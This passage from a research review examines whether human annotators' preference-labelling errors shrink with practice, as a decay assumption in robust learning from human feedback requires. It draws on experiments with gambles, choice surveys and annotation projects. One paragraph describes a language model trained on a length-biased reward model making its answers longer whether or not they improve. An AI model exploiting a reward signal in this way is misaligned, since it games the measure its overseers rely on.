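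The closest thing to decay in the review is a proposed mechanism called annealing, in which the brain makes choices noisier when rewards fall or the surroundings change, then reduces the noise as the person finds actions that are rewarded. In the choice model, the scale parameter λ drops and then recovers. But annealing concerns choice noise, which the definition of decay doesn't restrict, and the noise returns whenever the surroundings change. Cohen and colleagues also note that people often get bored and start exploring when a task becomes too predictable, so an annotator might become less steady after thousands of labels. They call the connection between theory and data in this field "largely speculative".

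In the other exploration study, from 2014, Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced a game now called the Horizon Task. Thirty-one students each played 320 short games with two slot machines, one of which paid more on average. The experimenters chose the first four plays of each game, and the student then had either one free choice or six. When students had six, they made their first free choice more randomly and favoured the machine they knew less about. They picked that machine half the time even when its average payout so far was 8 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 100.

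A program that inferred preferences from those choices would overrate the lesser-known machine by 8 points. But the student isn't making a mistake, because she is giving up points now for information she can use later. That information loses value as her remaining choices run out. Wilson and colleagues also found that choices became less random over the six free plays. Errors of this sort can therefore shrink, but an annotator who only compares answers and never gets to use the better one has little reason to explore.

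A later study with the same game comes closer to supporting the assumption, because it measured improvement against a known correct answer. In *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) tested 298 younger and older adults and counted how often they picked the machine with the higher true average payout. Overall, both age groups were right about three times in four, and in the longer games their accuracy rose over the six free choices. But the players saw the payout after every choice, and the improvement lasted only until the next game, when the payouts were reset.

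The two remaining works build learning into their models as an assumption. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), each customer arrives, reads some past reviews, makes one choice and never comes back. The model assumes that once a customer has read a large enough number N of reviews of an option, her estimate of its value lies within 1/(16√N) of their average. With 100 reviews, that is about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average itself typically misses the true value by up to 0.05, and this error also shrinks as 1/√N, so her total error falls at roughly that rate. Since N counts the reviews she reads, her accuracy comes from other people's experience rather than her own practice.

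N also doesn't necessarily grow with time. If every customer sees every past review, a few unlucky early reviews can put all later customers off the better option, so nobody tries it again and its estimate stays wrong. Immorlica and colleagues make the errors shrink by having the platform divide the early customers into groups that cannot see each other's reviews, then show the combined reviews to everyone who comes later.

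The learning user in Yao and colleagues' model does return, and after each choice she finds out how much she enjoyed the item. If her estimates fail to converge, the algorithm loses its guarantee and regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Yao and colleagues tested the algorithm only on synthetic data, which cannot show whether real users learn at the assumed rate. A related paper, *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), cites the same two exploration studies for a more modest claim, that users learn what items are worth by exploring them. The studies support that claim much better than they support a cap of C·t^(ρ−1).

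### Why averaging gives an exponent of one half

The best argument for a power law comes from elementary statistics. Suppose someone tries an option n times, and each time her enjoyment equals the option's true utility plus an independent random disturbance with standard deviation s. If she values the option at her average enjoyment, the variance of her estimate is s²/n, so her typical error is s/√n. With s = 1, the error is 1 after the first try, 0.1 after a hundred and 0.01 after ten thousand. Averaging therefore makes errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2), which matches the assumed decay, n^(ρ−1), with ρ = ½.

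A wrong first impression fades even faster. Suppose she begins by undervaluing the option by 1 and gives that belief as much weight as ten experiences. After n real experiences, the belief lowers her estimate by 10/(10 + n), which is 0.1 after 90 experiences and 0.01 after 990. Immorlica and colleagues make the same point about customers, whose strong prior beliefs lose influence in proportion to the number of reviews. In the long run, most of her error comes from chance variation in her experiences.

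This matches the definition closely but not perfectly, because s/√n describes a typical error and the definition caps every error. The error of a running average occasionally exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n, so no constant C works forever at exactly ρ = ½, though any slightly larger exponent will do. Also, n counts only experiences of one option. If 10,000 experiences are spread evenly over 100 unrelated kinds of film, the viewer has tried each kind 100 times and her typical error is 0.1 instead of 0.01, which makes C ten times as large but leaves the exponent unchanged.

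The argument depends on the person experiencing outcomes, as a film viewer does. An annotator who has compared 10,000 pairs of answers to medical questions may have only impressions of the texts, and no experience of what the advice does for patients. If each impression equals the true utility gap plus a fixed bias b plus random noise, averaging them removes the noise but not b, so her answers become more consistent but settle on a value that is off by b.

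Someone who judges which of two jokes is funnier experiences the outcome as she reads, so the averaging argument could apply to her own taste. The argument is much weaker when the label depends on an outcome she can't experience by reading, such as whether a diagnosis is correct or whether the authorities will accept a tax form.

### When experience comes with feedback

Daniel Kahneman studied how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were good. Although they expected to disagree, they mostly agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). They concluded that the likely quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that this learning requires immediate and accurate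 feedback, which experience can provide only if the task is predictable.

Klein's best-known examples are commanders of firefighting crews. They usually thought of only one plan, checked it by imagining how it would play out, and found it good enough. They could do this because they had learned to recognise many patterns over more than a decade of real and simulated fires. A commander also sees fairly soon whether a plan is working.

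Clinical psychologists did much worse. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinicians, with simple statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. Clinicians learn the results of many such forecasts only long afterwards, if at all.

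A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein also discuss, separates noise from bias. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements and tested the models and the clinicians on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Since each model reproduced its clinician's habits, including the bad ones, its advantage came from consistency. Professionals' judgements can evidently retain much choice noise, so experience doesn't guarantee even the first of the five premises, that practice makes answers less erratic.

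Feedback can also fail to change a judge's mind. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident that he understood each new candidate. An annotator's growing confidence is therefore poor evidence that their errors are shrinking.

Labelling tasks differ widely on these conditions. The case for errors shrinking is good when a programmer compares two pieces of code by running both against a set of tests, because the tests give fast, accurate feedback on whether the code works. When someone compares two answers about a historical date, the subject is predictable, but the case depends on whether the project is designed to point out mistakes, since the annotator won't otherwise learn from them. The case is weak when someone compares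 two pieces of career advice, because the outcome may be impossible to predict from the text and the annotator won't see it anyway. Whether annotators' measured accuracy fits this pattern is a question for later evidence.

### What practice curves say about the rate

The assumption also requires people to improve at a particular rate. The work usually cited for a power law is a 1981 paper by Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom on the power law of practice. This law states that the time a person needs for a task falls as a power of the number of times they have done it, so time plotted against practice is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If labelling errors fell in the same way with a power of −½, the decay exponent would again be one half.

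In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that individual people follow an exponential curve rather than a power law. With an exponential curve, each repetition removes the same fraction of the time that the person can still save, whereas with a power law that fraction keeps shrinking, so late progress is much slower. *Refining the Law of Practice* attributes the power law to averaging over participants. In a clear majority of the experimental tasks it covers, the data supported a delayed exponential, in which improvement starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down again.

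All these findings concern response times. An annotator may get faster because she has learned what to look for, or because she no longer reads to the end. As she gets faster, her error rate could fall, stay the same or rise. Practice curves are therefore evidence about the shapes learning can take, but they don't give an estimate of ρ for labelling errors.

The dispute over averaging matters for labels too, because annotation projects usually pool data from many people. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) contains a proof that averaging curves of other shapes can produce a power function. For example, suppose each annotator's error after n labels is e^(−rn), and the learning rate r varies between annotators according to a gamma distribution with shape ½ and mean 1/200. The average error is then exactly 1/√(1 + n/100). For large n, this is very close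 to 10/√n, a power law with ρ = ½, although each annotator's curve is exponential.

After 10,000 labels each, the average error in this example is about 0.1. An annotator who learns at the mean rate has almost no error left. But about 9% of annotators learn so slowly that they still have more than half of their original error, and they account for about three quarters of the average. A designer who took ρ = ½ and C = 10 from the pooled curve would set a cap of 0.1 at that point. That cap would be far too cautious for most annotators, but these slow learners would have errors at least five times as large.

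Averages can also hide sudden jumps. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes research on four tasks in which the group averages followed smooth power laws but the individual learners looked quite different. Suppose an annotator misreads an instruction, which causes a corruption of 0.5, and notices the mistake after 3,000 labels. Her errors have decayed, but the constant C must still be at least 27 to cover her at ρ = ½, since 27/√3,000 is about 0.5. A project with many such annotators, each noticing at a different time, would produce a smooth average error curve that describes none of them.

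### The arithmetic of an error floor

The level at which the error curve flattens out matters more than the curve's shape. An error floor is the level below which an annotator's error does not fall with any amount of practice. The table below compares an exponential curve with a time constant of 200 labels, the power law that comes from averaging, and the same power law with a floor of 0.05 added. One annotator supplies all the labels, and errors are in units of utility. The totals assume that every error is as large as the curve allows. The last column gives the smallest ρ for which some constant C keeps the curve within the bound for any number of labels.

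| Error at the nth label | Error at label 10,000 | Total over 10,000 labels | Total over 1,000,000 labels | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−n/200) | practically 0 | 199.5 | 199.5 | 0 |
| n^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 198.5 | 1,998.5 | ½ |
| n^(−1/2) + 0.05 | 0.06 | 698.5 | 51,998.5 | 1 |

Over 10,000 labels, the exponential curve and the plain power law produce almost the same total error. Nearly all of the exponential curve's total builds up in the first thousand labels, and it stays at about 200 however many labels follow, while the power law's total keeps growing slowly. Since the regret from choice noise alone grows as √T, neither curve changes the rate that RoSMID can achieve.

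The floor adds 500 to the total over 10,000 labels and 50,000 over a million. After about 1,600 labels, it has contributed as much as the shrinking part of the error, and from then on it contributes more. Total corruption grows in proportion to the number of labels, which corresponds to ρ = 1, or no decay. An annotator whose error has fallen from 1.05 to 0.06 still doesn't meet the third premise, that her error keeps falling towards zero.

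For a project of fixed length, the designer can keep ρ = ½ by choosing a large enough C. The third curve needs C = 6 for 10,000 labels and C = 51 for a million. This satisfies the definition but weakens the guarantee, because the regret bound in Cheng and colleagues' proof grows with the square of C once C is large. The cap on errors also no longer describes learning, since it covers the floor of 0.05 only because the project ends before the cap falls below that level.

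In the one-dimensional example behind the lower bound on regret, a permanent bias of 0.05 can completely hide the best option and reduce utility by 0.025 per round. The total loss is 250 over 10,000 rounds and 25,000 over a million.

A small floor is also hard to detect. With a logistic link, a corruption of 0.05 changes a choice probability by at most 1.25 percentage points. Distinguishing a 51.25% rate from 50%, even at two standard errors, takes about 6,400 comparisons whose true gap is known. A learning curve that is still falling after a few hundred labels is equally compatible with a floor of zero and a floor of 0.05.

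### What could keep errors above zero

Errors can stop shrinking when a user is caught in the vicious circle that Yao and colleagues describe, in which she keeps refusing items she underrates. A recommender can break the circle by getting her to try a few of those items. Habits of judgement are harder to correct because she applies them to every new comparison.

Some such habits survive a great deal of training. In 1969, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases a psychological experiment should include. The experts relied on intuition, ignored rules they certainly knew, and got the answers wrong. According to Kahneman and Klein, many later studies confirmed that some professionals keep making various intuitive errors. This is good evidence that expert judgement generally has an error floor, but it doesn't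 show how high the floor is for any particular labelling task.

Errors that look random can also have a systematic part. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) had 65 people play the Horizon Task and, without telling them, presented the same choice twice, several minutes apart. People were more consistent across the two occasions than they would have been if the apparent randomness in their choices were pure, independent noise. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability was a systematic response to what was on the screen that the standard model left out. The other 86% may include further systematic influences unrelated to the screen, such as mood. Repeating a question averages out the random part but not the response to the screen, so a model that treats all the variability as choice noise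 underestimates the possible corruption. The experiment did not establish whether the systematic part fades over thousands of choices.

In labels for language models, a bias toward long answers or a confident tone could form a floor, because nothing in the ordinary work of comparing two answers would correct it. An annotator who prefers the more confident of two wrong answers gets the same pay and the same lack of feedback as one who prefers the more careful answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found directional inconsistency in human ratings this year, which shows that errors in such data do not simply cancel. But a bias only counts as a floor if it also persists as the same annotator gains experience, and a dataset that pools many people's ratings over a short period cannot establish that.

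A bias towards some feature affects a comparison only if the two answers differ in that feature. Suppose an annotator adds 0.05 to an answer's perceived utility for every extra 100 words, although on reflection she doesn't value length for its own sake. The corruption is zero when two answers are equally long and 0.5 when they differ by 1,000 words. With that 1,000-word difference, she picks the longer of two equally good answers 62.2% of the time, and she still picks the longer one more often than not when the shorter one is better by 0.4.

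If length had nothing to do with which model wrote an answer, the annotator's bias toward longer answers would roughly cancel in a comparison of two models over many prompts. Training a reward model on the same labels is riskier, because the reward model can learn to reward length itself. A language model trained on that reward can then make its answers longer whether or not they get better. As the answers being compared come to differ more in length, the corruption in her labels grows, even if her bias per word stays the same and she becomes faster and more consistent with every label.

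## Whether repeated choices become steadier and more accurate

The first premise, that answers become less erratic with practice, needs to be tested separately from the second, that they come closer to the person's true preference. The second is much harder to test because the right answers to preference questions aren't known. Economists and psychologists have studied both premises using choices between gambles and surveys about travel and conservation. Participants usually get no feedback, which makes them a fair comparison for annotators.

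### The same gambles, many times over

In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, Hey (2001) tested whether the noise in people's choices between gambles fades with repetition. According to *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025), 53 people faced the same 100 pairs of gambles in five sessions, at least two days apart. The noise faded for some of them, but for others it stayed so high that Hey still had difficulty identifying the preferences behind their choices.

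Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) ran a similar experiment with more people, the first in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*. In one session, 155 participants chose between the gambles in the same 50 pairs four times. Each gamble had three possible payouts, between a loss of £1 and a gain of £5, with the probabilities written as eighths. The computer played out one of the chosen gambles for real money at the end, so participants had a reason to pick what they preferred. They saw no outcomes before then.

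When the same person chose between the same pair of gambles twice, the two answers matched 80.7% of the time. If someone picks a particular gamble with probability p each time, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a match rate of 80.7% implies that p is either 89.2% or 10.8%.

Consistency rose slightly with repetition. When two runs through the pairs were compared, using a later run in place of the first raised the odds of a match by 20 to 23%, or about three percentage points at this level of consistency. Most of the gain came early, as Spicer and colleagues found no further trend when they left out the comparison between the first two runs.

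In their second, longer experiment, 28 people went through another set of 75 pairs 12 times over three days within a week, making 900 choices each. Mean consistency was 76.0%, and this time it kept rising after the first two runs. The result supports the first premise, at least for people who see the same questions again, but annotators usually see new ones.

In both experiments, answers also matched less often when more runs separated them. If each person had a fixed preference and made independent random errors, the separation would not matter. People may have remembered their recent answers, although in the second experiment it made no difference whether the two answers came from the same day. Alternatively, their preferences may have drifted. People were no more consistent when the order of the questions stayed the same, although Spicer and colleagues had originally suspected that the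 order was responsible.

### Did the choices get better?

The simplest standard for a gamble is its expected value, the average payout weighted by the probabilities. In the first experiment, agreement with expected value fell by about 1.7 percentage points per run, with a downward trend for 87.7% of participants. In the second, agreement did not change significantly, though 71.4% of participants had a downward trend. People moved towards simple, cautious rules instead. They increasingly picked the gamble less likely to give the worst payout in the first experiment, and the one whose worst payout was less bad in the second.

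People may reasonably prefer an option with a lower expected value. A cautious person, for example, might take £2.70 for certain over a coin toss between £1 and £5, which is worth £3 on average. Spicer and colleagues therefore also fitted a utility function to each participant, in which a gain of x pounds has utility x^α. An exponent α below 1 means that each extra pound matters less than the one before. The average α in the first experiment was 0.54. For someone with that exponent, £5 has only 2.4 times the utility of £1, and the coin toss is as good as £2.65 for certain.

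If practice made people's choices reflect their preferences more accurately, those choices should have increasingly agreed with their fitted utilities. Agreement rose by 0.3 percentage points per run in the first experiment and fell by 0.2 in the second, but neither change was statistically reliable. The results don't rule out a small improvement. In the first experiment, agreement rose between the first two runs, when most of the gain in consistency also occurred.

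The fitted utilities are also an imperfect standard for judging the choices, because they are estimated from those same choices. If a participant overrates safe gambles in every run, the mistake becomes part of her fitted utility function. If she corrects it in the last run, her new choices may agree less with a function fitted mostly to the old ones. The test can detect a decline in random errors when the underlying pattern of choice is stable, but it can't show whether that pattern reflects the participant's true preferences.

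The move towards cautious rules is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some participants may have discovered that they strongly dislike bad payouts, while others may have grown tired and started looking at only one number. Participants also answered faster as the experiments went on, which fits both explanations.

Only a few pairs in the two experiments had a right answer, meaning that one gamble was better for anyone who prefers more money to less. Practice did not improve choices on these pairs. In the second experiment, the odds of choosing the better gamble fell by about 14% with each run, while consistency on the other pairs rose. This is weak evidence because it comes from 28 people and two pairs. In the first experiment, which had three such pairs, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

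### A more favourable experiment

Dohmen and Gerasimou found more improvement. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of two, three or four gambles five times, again without feedback. Participants could postpone a choice at the risk of a small fee, so they did not have to answer when unsure. Two of the menus were pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. The number of people who failed to choose the better gamble in at least one of these pairs fell from 21 in the first round to nine in the last.

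People's choices also became more coherent. The share of participants whose 15 choices all fitted a single ranking of the gambles rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last. Average response time fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds, so in this case people became faster without becoming more careless.

The two teams may have got different results on the pairs with a right answer for several reasons. Spicer and colleagues excluded people who often got those pairs wrong, which removed the participants with the most room to improve. Participants in their second experiment also made 900 choices each, compared with 75 in the other study. Perhaps people improve over the first few repetitions and get worse when they tire. Neither study was designed to test this, but it would matter a lot for annotators who supply thousands of labels.

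Coherence is also a weaker standard than accuracy. An annotator who always picks the longer of two answers follows a single ranking, so she would count as rational in every round.

Dohmen and Gerasimou have some more direct evidence that later choices were better. If a participant had chosen differently from the same pair of gambles in the first and last rounds, the experimenters told her so at the end, without saying which choice had come first, and asked which gamble she now preferred. In 71% of cases, participants named the one they had chosen last. In 25.5%, they named the one they had chosen first, and in the rest they didn't know. This suggests that many of the changes were corrections, but participants may have named their last choice because they remembered it or were still using the rule that produced it.

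Inconsistent choices aren't necessarily errors. Of the 308 participants, 80 made choices that fitted one stable ranking across all 75 decisions, but the choices of 46 of those 80 people fitted only if the researchers counted some of their switching as indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles might match her own earlier answer only half the time without choosing a worse option. If she later becomes consistent on that pair, she may have adopted a rule for breaking ties.

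Two other experiments that Dohmen and Gerasimou review gave conflicting results on whether people need feedback to improve. In 2006, Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker had 52 students choose repeatedly between gambles. Those who saw their chosen gambles played out moved closer to maximising expected utility, while those who saw no outcomes did not. In 2015, Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt found that 54 students violated the principles of expected utility less often over four repetitions, even without feedback. Practice alone can evidently make choices more coherent, but not reliably.

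### Choice noise over the course of a survey

Stated-choice surveys provide evidence from more ordinary decisions. A respondent might choose between a slow, cheap train and a fast, expensive one, then answer a series of similar questions with different times and prices. Researchers use the answers to estimate how much people value the time, the money and so on. Because the questions differ, researchers can't simply check whether the answers match. Instead, they estimate a scale parameter for each position in the sequence. For a choice between two options, the model is

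P(first option at position t) = σ(λ_t × utility gap),

with λ₁ set to 1. Researchers usually call a rise in λ_t learning and a fall fatigue. The order of the questions should vary at random between respondents. Otherwise, a survey that happens to start with easy questions can make it look as if people are getting tired.

The most cited result is from Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly, who reported in 1994 that scale fell significantly over a survey of up to 16 questions. They attributed the fall to fatigue. Their finding became a standard argument for keeping surveys short, although it came from a single dataset. In *Not bored yet* (2012), Hess, Hensher and Daly examined five surveys from Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States, in which each respondent answered between eight and 16 questions in random order. They found no general downward trend. In one of three samples from a survey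 about toll roads in Atlanta, scale rose, especially after the fourth question. In others it fluctuated without a clear direction.

The earlier studies that Hess and colleagues review are just as mixed. Several found that scale rose over the first six to ten questions, and in some of these it then fell. Others found a decline or no change. None of these results resembles steady improvement over thousands of questions. At best, they suggest a short period in which people get used to the task, similar to the early gain in the first gambling experiment.

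A single curve for a whole sample can also misrepresent the individuals in it. In *Learning and fatigue effects revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) showed that the estimated size of learning and fatigue effects depends on whether the model allows people to differ in their tastes and in how random their choices are. They argue that this explains a significant part of the disagreement between studies.

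In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) asked 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland 16 questions about paying more tax to save rare fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. They compared the first eight answers, the next four and the last four. When they modelled everyone as following the same pattern, scale was 12% lower in the last four answers than in the middle four, as if people had tired.

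A model that allowed people to follow different patterns fitted much better. It estimated that about 66% of people had stable preferences and a stable scale, about 17% changed in scale, and another 17% changed in what they valued. Most of those who changed did so both early and late in the survey. Campbell and colleagues call any early difference "learning" and any late difference "fatigue", but the names refer only to timing. Among the people whose scale changed, the first eight choices were less random than the middle four, the opposite of what one would expect if practice made them steadier.

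### A change in scale, written as corruption

Even if scale did rise steadily, it would say little about the errors that matter most for the decay assumption. Let Δ be the true utility gap, measured so that the annotator's eventual scale is 1. At scale λ_t, she chooses the first option with probability σ(λ_tΔ). This is the same as σ(Δ + c_t) if

c_t = (λ_t − 1)Δ.

A temporarily low scale therefore fits the formal definition of corruption. With a gap of 1, halving the scale gives a corruption of −0.5 and lowers the better option's share of choices from 73.1% to 62.2%. Because the corruption shrinks along with the gap, the better option's share stays above half as long as the scale is above zero.

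In the earlier lower-bound example, a steady bias of 0.01 was enough to hide the best option completely. Halving the scale can't do that, because when two options differ by only 0.01, it creates a corruption of just 0.005, and the better one still wins slightly more often. But for a small gap, halving the scale also halves the better option's lead over 50%, so a program needs about four times as many labels to detect that lead.

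A rising scale can even satisfy the decay assumption exactly. Suppose λ_t = 1 − 0.5/√t and no gap is larger than 2. Corruption from the change in scale is then at most 1/√t, which is the decay bound with C = 1 and ρ = ½. Now suppose that the annotator also misperceives every gap between a certain pair of options by a fixed amount b. Her total corruption on that pair becomes

c_t = (λ_t − 1)Δ + λ_t·b.

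As her scale rises from 0.5 to 1, the part of the corruption that comes from low scale disappears, but the part that comes from the bias doubles from b/2 to b. The total corruption therefore approaches b instead of zero, though a researcher who tracked only the scale would see a clear case of learning.

When Hess and colleagues allowed scale to vary from question to question in the surveys, their estimates of how much people would pay to save time hardly changed. Each estimate is the ratio of the weight on time to the weight on money, and a change in scale multiplies both by the same number. If respondents systematically gave too little weight to time, a higher scale would not correct it.

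### Systematic errors that fade, and one that appears late

The Danish survey offers better evidence for decay because its model can separate one systematic error from scale. Respondents chose between two unnamed trips, one on the left and one on the right, that differed only in time and cost. Hess and colleagues added a constant to the utility of the left-hand trip to capture any tendency to pick it because of its position. Such a tendency fits the definition of a corruption, since nobody really prefers a trip for being on the left.

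Among the 1,725 non-commuters, the constant was so large at the first question that the researchers could not detect any significant effect of travel time. It then fell rapidly, so this systematic error did shrink with experience, without feedback. But the estimated scale also dropped sharply between the first and second questions, and anyone who looked only at scale would have concluded that people were already tired by the second question.

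An annotator can become more accurate but less consistent when a bias disappears. Suppose the true gap between two options is 0.5, the better option appears equally often on each side, and a bias of 1 favours the left. The annotator picks the better option 59.8% of the time, and if she sees the same question again in the same layout, her answers match 61.6% of the time. Without the bias, her accuracy rises to 62.2%, but her consistency falls to 53% because the bias no longer leads her to repeat the same mistakes.

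Similar constants also tended to shrink in the other surveys, but they are harder to interpret there. In the Sydney survey, for example, one option was the respondent's current trip, which people may have had good reasons to favour.

Hess and colleagues also describe a 2008 study by Ian Bateman and colleagues, who asked people several times how much they would pay for unfamiliar goods that have no market price. At first, the answers depended on the amounts mentioned in the questions, an effect called anchoring, and on whether the researchers asked one question or two. Both effects shrank and eventually disappeared as people valued more goods. This fits the economist Charles Plott's hypothesis that people discover their preferences through practice, and it is some of the best evidence for the second premise. But it shows only that the answers stopped depending on how the researchers asked,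 and all the formats could still share a bias.

Biases that come from layout or wording may be unusually easy to lose, because people have no reason to keep them once they understand the task. Other systematic changes appear only after some practice. In the Lough Melvin survey, Campbell and colleagues estimate that about 12% of people had different preferences in the last four questions. On average, these people no longer placed any detectable value on saving another species of fish, and they paid more attention to cost. They may have learned what they really wanted, or they may have simplified a tedious task by ignoring the fish. If they were simplifying, a program that gives later labels more weight would rely most on their least careful answers.

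## Whether annotators improve with practice

Many annotation tasks have right answers, unlike most choices between gambles, and some annotators have worked on the same task for months. Studies of such work have found that accuracy improved in some projects, stayed stable in others and declined in a few. The clearest improvements came within the first minutes or hours, and no study found errors falling steadily towards zero. None of these studies followed individual annotators as they compared answers from language models, so they provide only indirect evidence about that kind of label.

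### Improvement over minutes and hours

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked each of 307 people from an online labour platform to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were free of barriers for a wheelchair user. The researchers had set the correct answers beforehand. Accuracy tended to rise as people worked through the photographs, although the published procedure includes no feedback on individual answers. The photographs came in random order, so the later ones were no easier on average.

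The whole job took less than five minutes on average, so annotators had only a brief warm-up. Most of the gain came on entrances without barriers, which people already labelled well. Their most common mistake was to overlook a barrier. Annotators with the vaguest instructions, who were told only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help, correctly labelled just 60% of the entrances with barriers. This mistake is biased in one direction, as corruption is, and practice reduced it much less.

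Some of these errors would have persisted however long the task lasted. The researchers counted a ramp without a handrail as a barrier, but only one of the three groups had instructions that mentioned handrails. That group was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the group with the vaguest instructions. Without feedback, the other groups had no way to discover the handrail rule.

Annotators improved more in a medical task. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Annotating Ambiguous Images*, hired five people without medical training to judge from scans how much height each of 3,761 vertebrae had lost. The workers labelled the whole set about 20 times each, half the time with a computer's suggested answers on the screen. The researchers scored the workers' labels against existing ones using F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Between training and the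 last three passes, the score rose by 6.8 points out of 100 without suggestions and by 9.2 points with them.

These workers had advantages that many annotators lack. Schmarje and colleagues trained them for the task and required a score of at least 60 before they could produce final labels. The workers also saw the same vertebrae repeatedly, so part of the gain may come from remembering particular images, which would not help with new ones. On the original test images, their labels without suggestions had a modest average score of 63.

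Both of these tasks involved less personal judgement than preference labelling does. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied a more subjective task, in which 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Over four weeks, each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. The repeated sets covered 150 dialogues, with five annotators for each. There were no correct answers to check against, so the researchers measured how well the annotators agreed with one another.

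Agreement hardly changed between the two rounds, going from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A difference this small could be due to chance. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among everyone else. Individual answers changed far more, and annotators kept only about 65% of their first-round technique labels in the second round. The most common change was from the broad technique "liking" to the more specific "labeling". Markiewicz and colleagues see this as a refinement, but it happened only 15 times among some 1,800 labels.

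The researchers also tested whether the later labels were more useful to a language model. They gave the model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and measured how well its answers matched the annotators' labels on 800 dialogues from the middle phase. The average overlap was 0.521 when the examples had early labels and 0.536 when they had late ones. Fine-tuning a smaller model produced a similarly small gain, from 0.268 to 0.275. In these tests, a technique counted as present if at least three of the five annotators had marked it. When the threshold was two annotators, the difference between early and late labels was no longer significant.

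This test can't tell whether the annotators learned or just formed habits. The researchers scored the models against labels that the same annotators produced in the middle phase, so a model does better if its examples reflect the annotators' habits from that phase, whether or not those habits are right. The late labels came straight after the middle phase, while the early ones came before it and before a meeting at which the researchers answered questions about the task. The late labels could therefore resemble the test labels more closely even if the annotators had only settled into shared habits without becoming more accurate.

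Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, also measured improvement indirectly. They compared the first 25 tweets that each of 44 students labelled for sentiment with the next 25. Within each half, they trained one program on a student's labels for easy tweets and another on the same student's labels for difficult ones, then used both to predict the student's other labels. The program trained on easy tweets predicted better in 13 of 54 comparisons in the first half and 36 of 54 in the second. Räbiger and colleagues suggest that unreliable early labels had hidden the difference. The result fits a short learning phase, but labels can become more predictable without becoming more correct.

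### Stable accuracy over months

The largest of these studies found almost no change. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million image annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers described parts of an image, wrote questions and answers about it, or verified those answers, in projects that ran for three to nine months. Hata and colleagues concentrated on people who completed at least 100 tasks, each containing several annotations, and compared the start of each person's work with the end.

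| Task | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verifying answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy moved up or down by about three percentage points on average, and the differences between workers lasted. Among people who wrote questions and answers, average accuracy over the first five tasks (70 question-answer pairs) predicted accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when everyone was assumed to perform at the overall average. Hata and colleagues noticed that many workers improved over their first few tasks and then levelled off.

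Accuracy was measured against other workers' votes. For verification, this meant the majority of three votes on each pair, probably including the worker's own. If all three workers have the same chance q of being right, each matches the majority unless the other two both disagree with her, which happens with probability q(1 − q). Suppose a shared misunderstanding leaves each worker right only 30% of the time on some kind of question. Each still matches the majority 79% of the time. If the misunderstanding worsens and accuracy falls to 10%, the match rate rises to 91%, and the workers appear to have improved.

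Hata and colleagues looked for errors that annotators shared by judging 1,000 descriptions and answers themselves. Their verdicts matched the majority's 98.2% of the time, so shared errors were probably rare in simple factual questions about pictures. The same check is much less informative for preferences, because the researchers' own judgement is just another opinion.

Long-term verifiers showed little sign of the improvement that the decay assumption requires. The median one cast about 9,000 votes. With ρ = ½, the cap on corruption at that point is about a thirteenth of the cap after the first task of 50 votes. Yet the share of votes that differed from the majority fell only from 11.9% to 11.0%, so either these workers had little corruption to begin with or most of it remained. Flat accuracy doesn't refute the assumption by itself, because the final 11% might all be choice noise.

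Hata and colleagues also tested whether workers are more accurate under pressure. They hid three gold items, questions with known correct answers, among the 58 questions in each task. To have their work accepted, some workers had to get 70% of recent gold items right and others 96%. Half of the workers could see their current score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and neither the threshold nor the visible score had a significant effect. Workers can see from such a score how well they are doing, but not which answers were wrong, so they can learn little from it.

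### Annotators and projects that get worse
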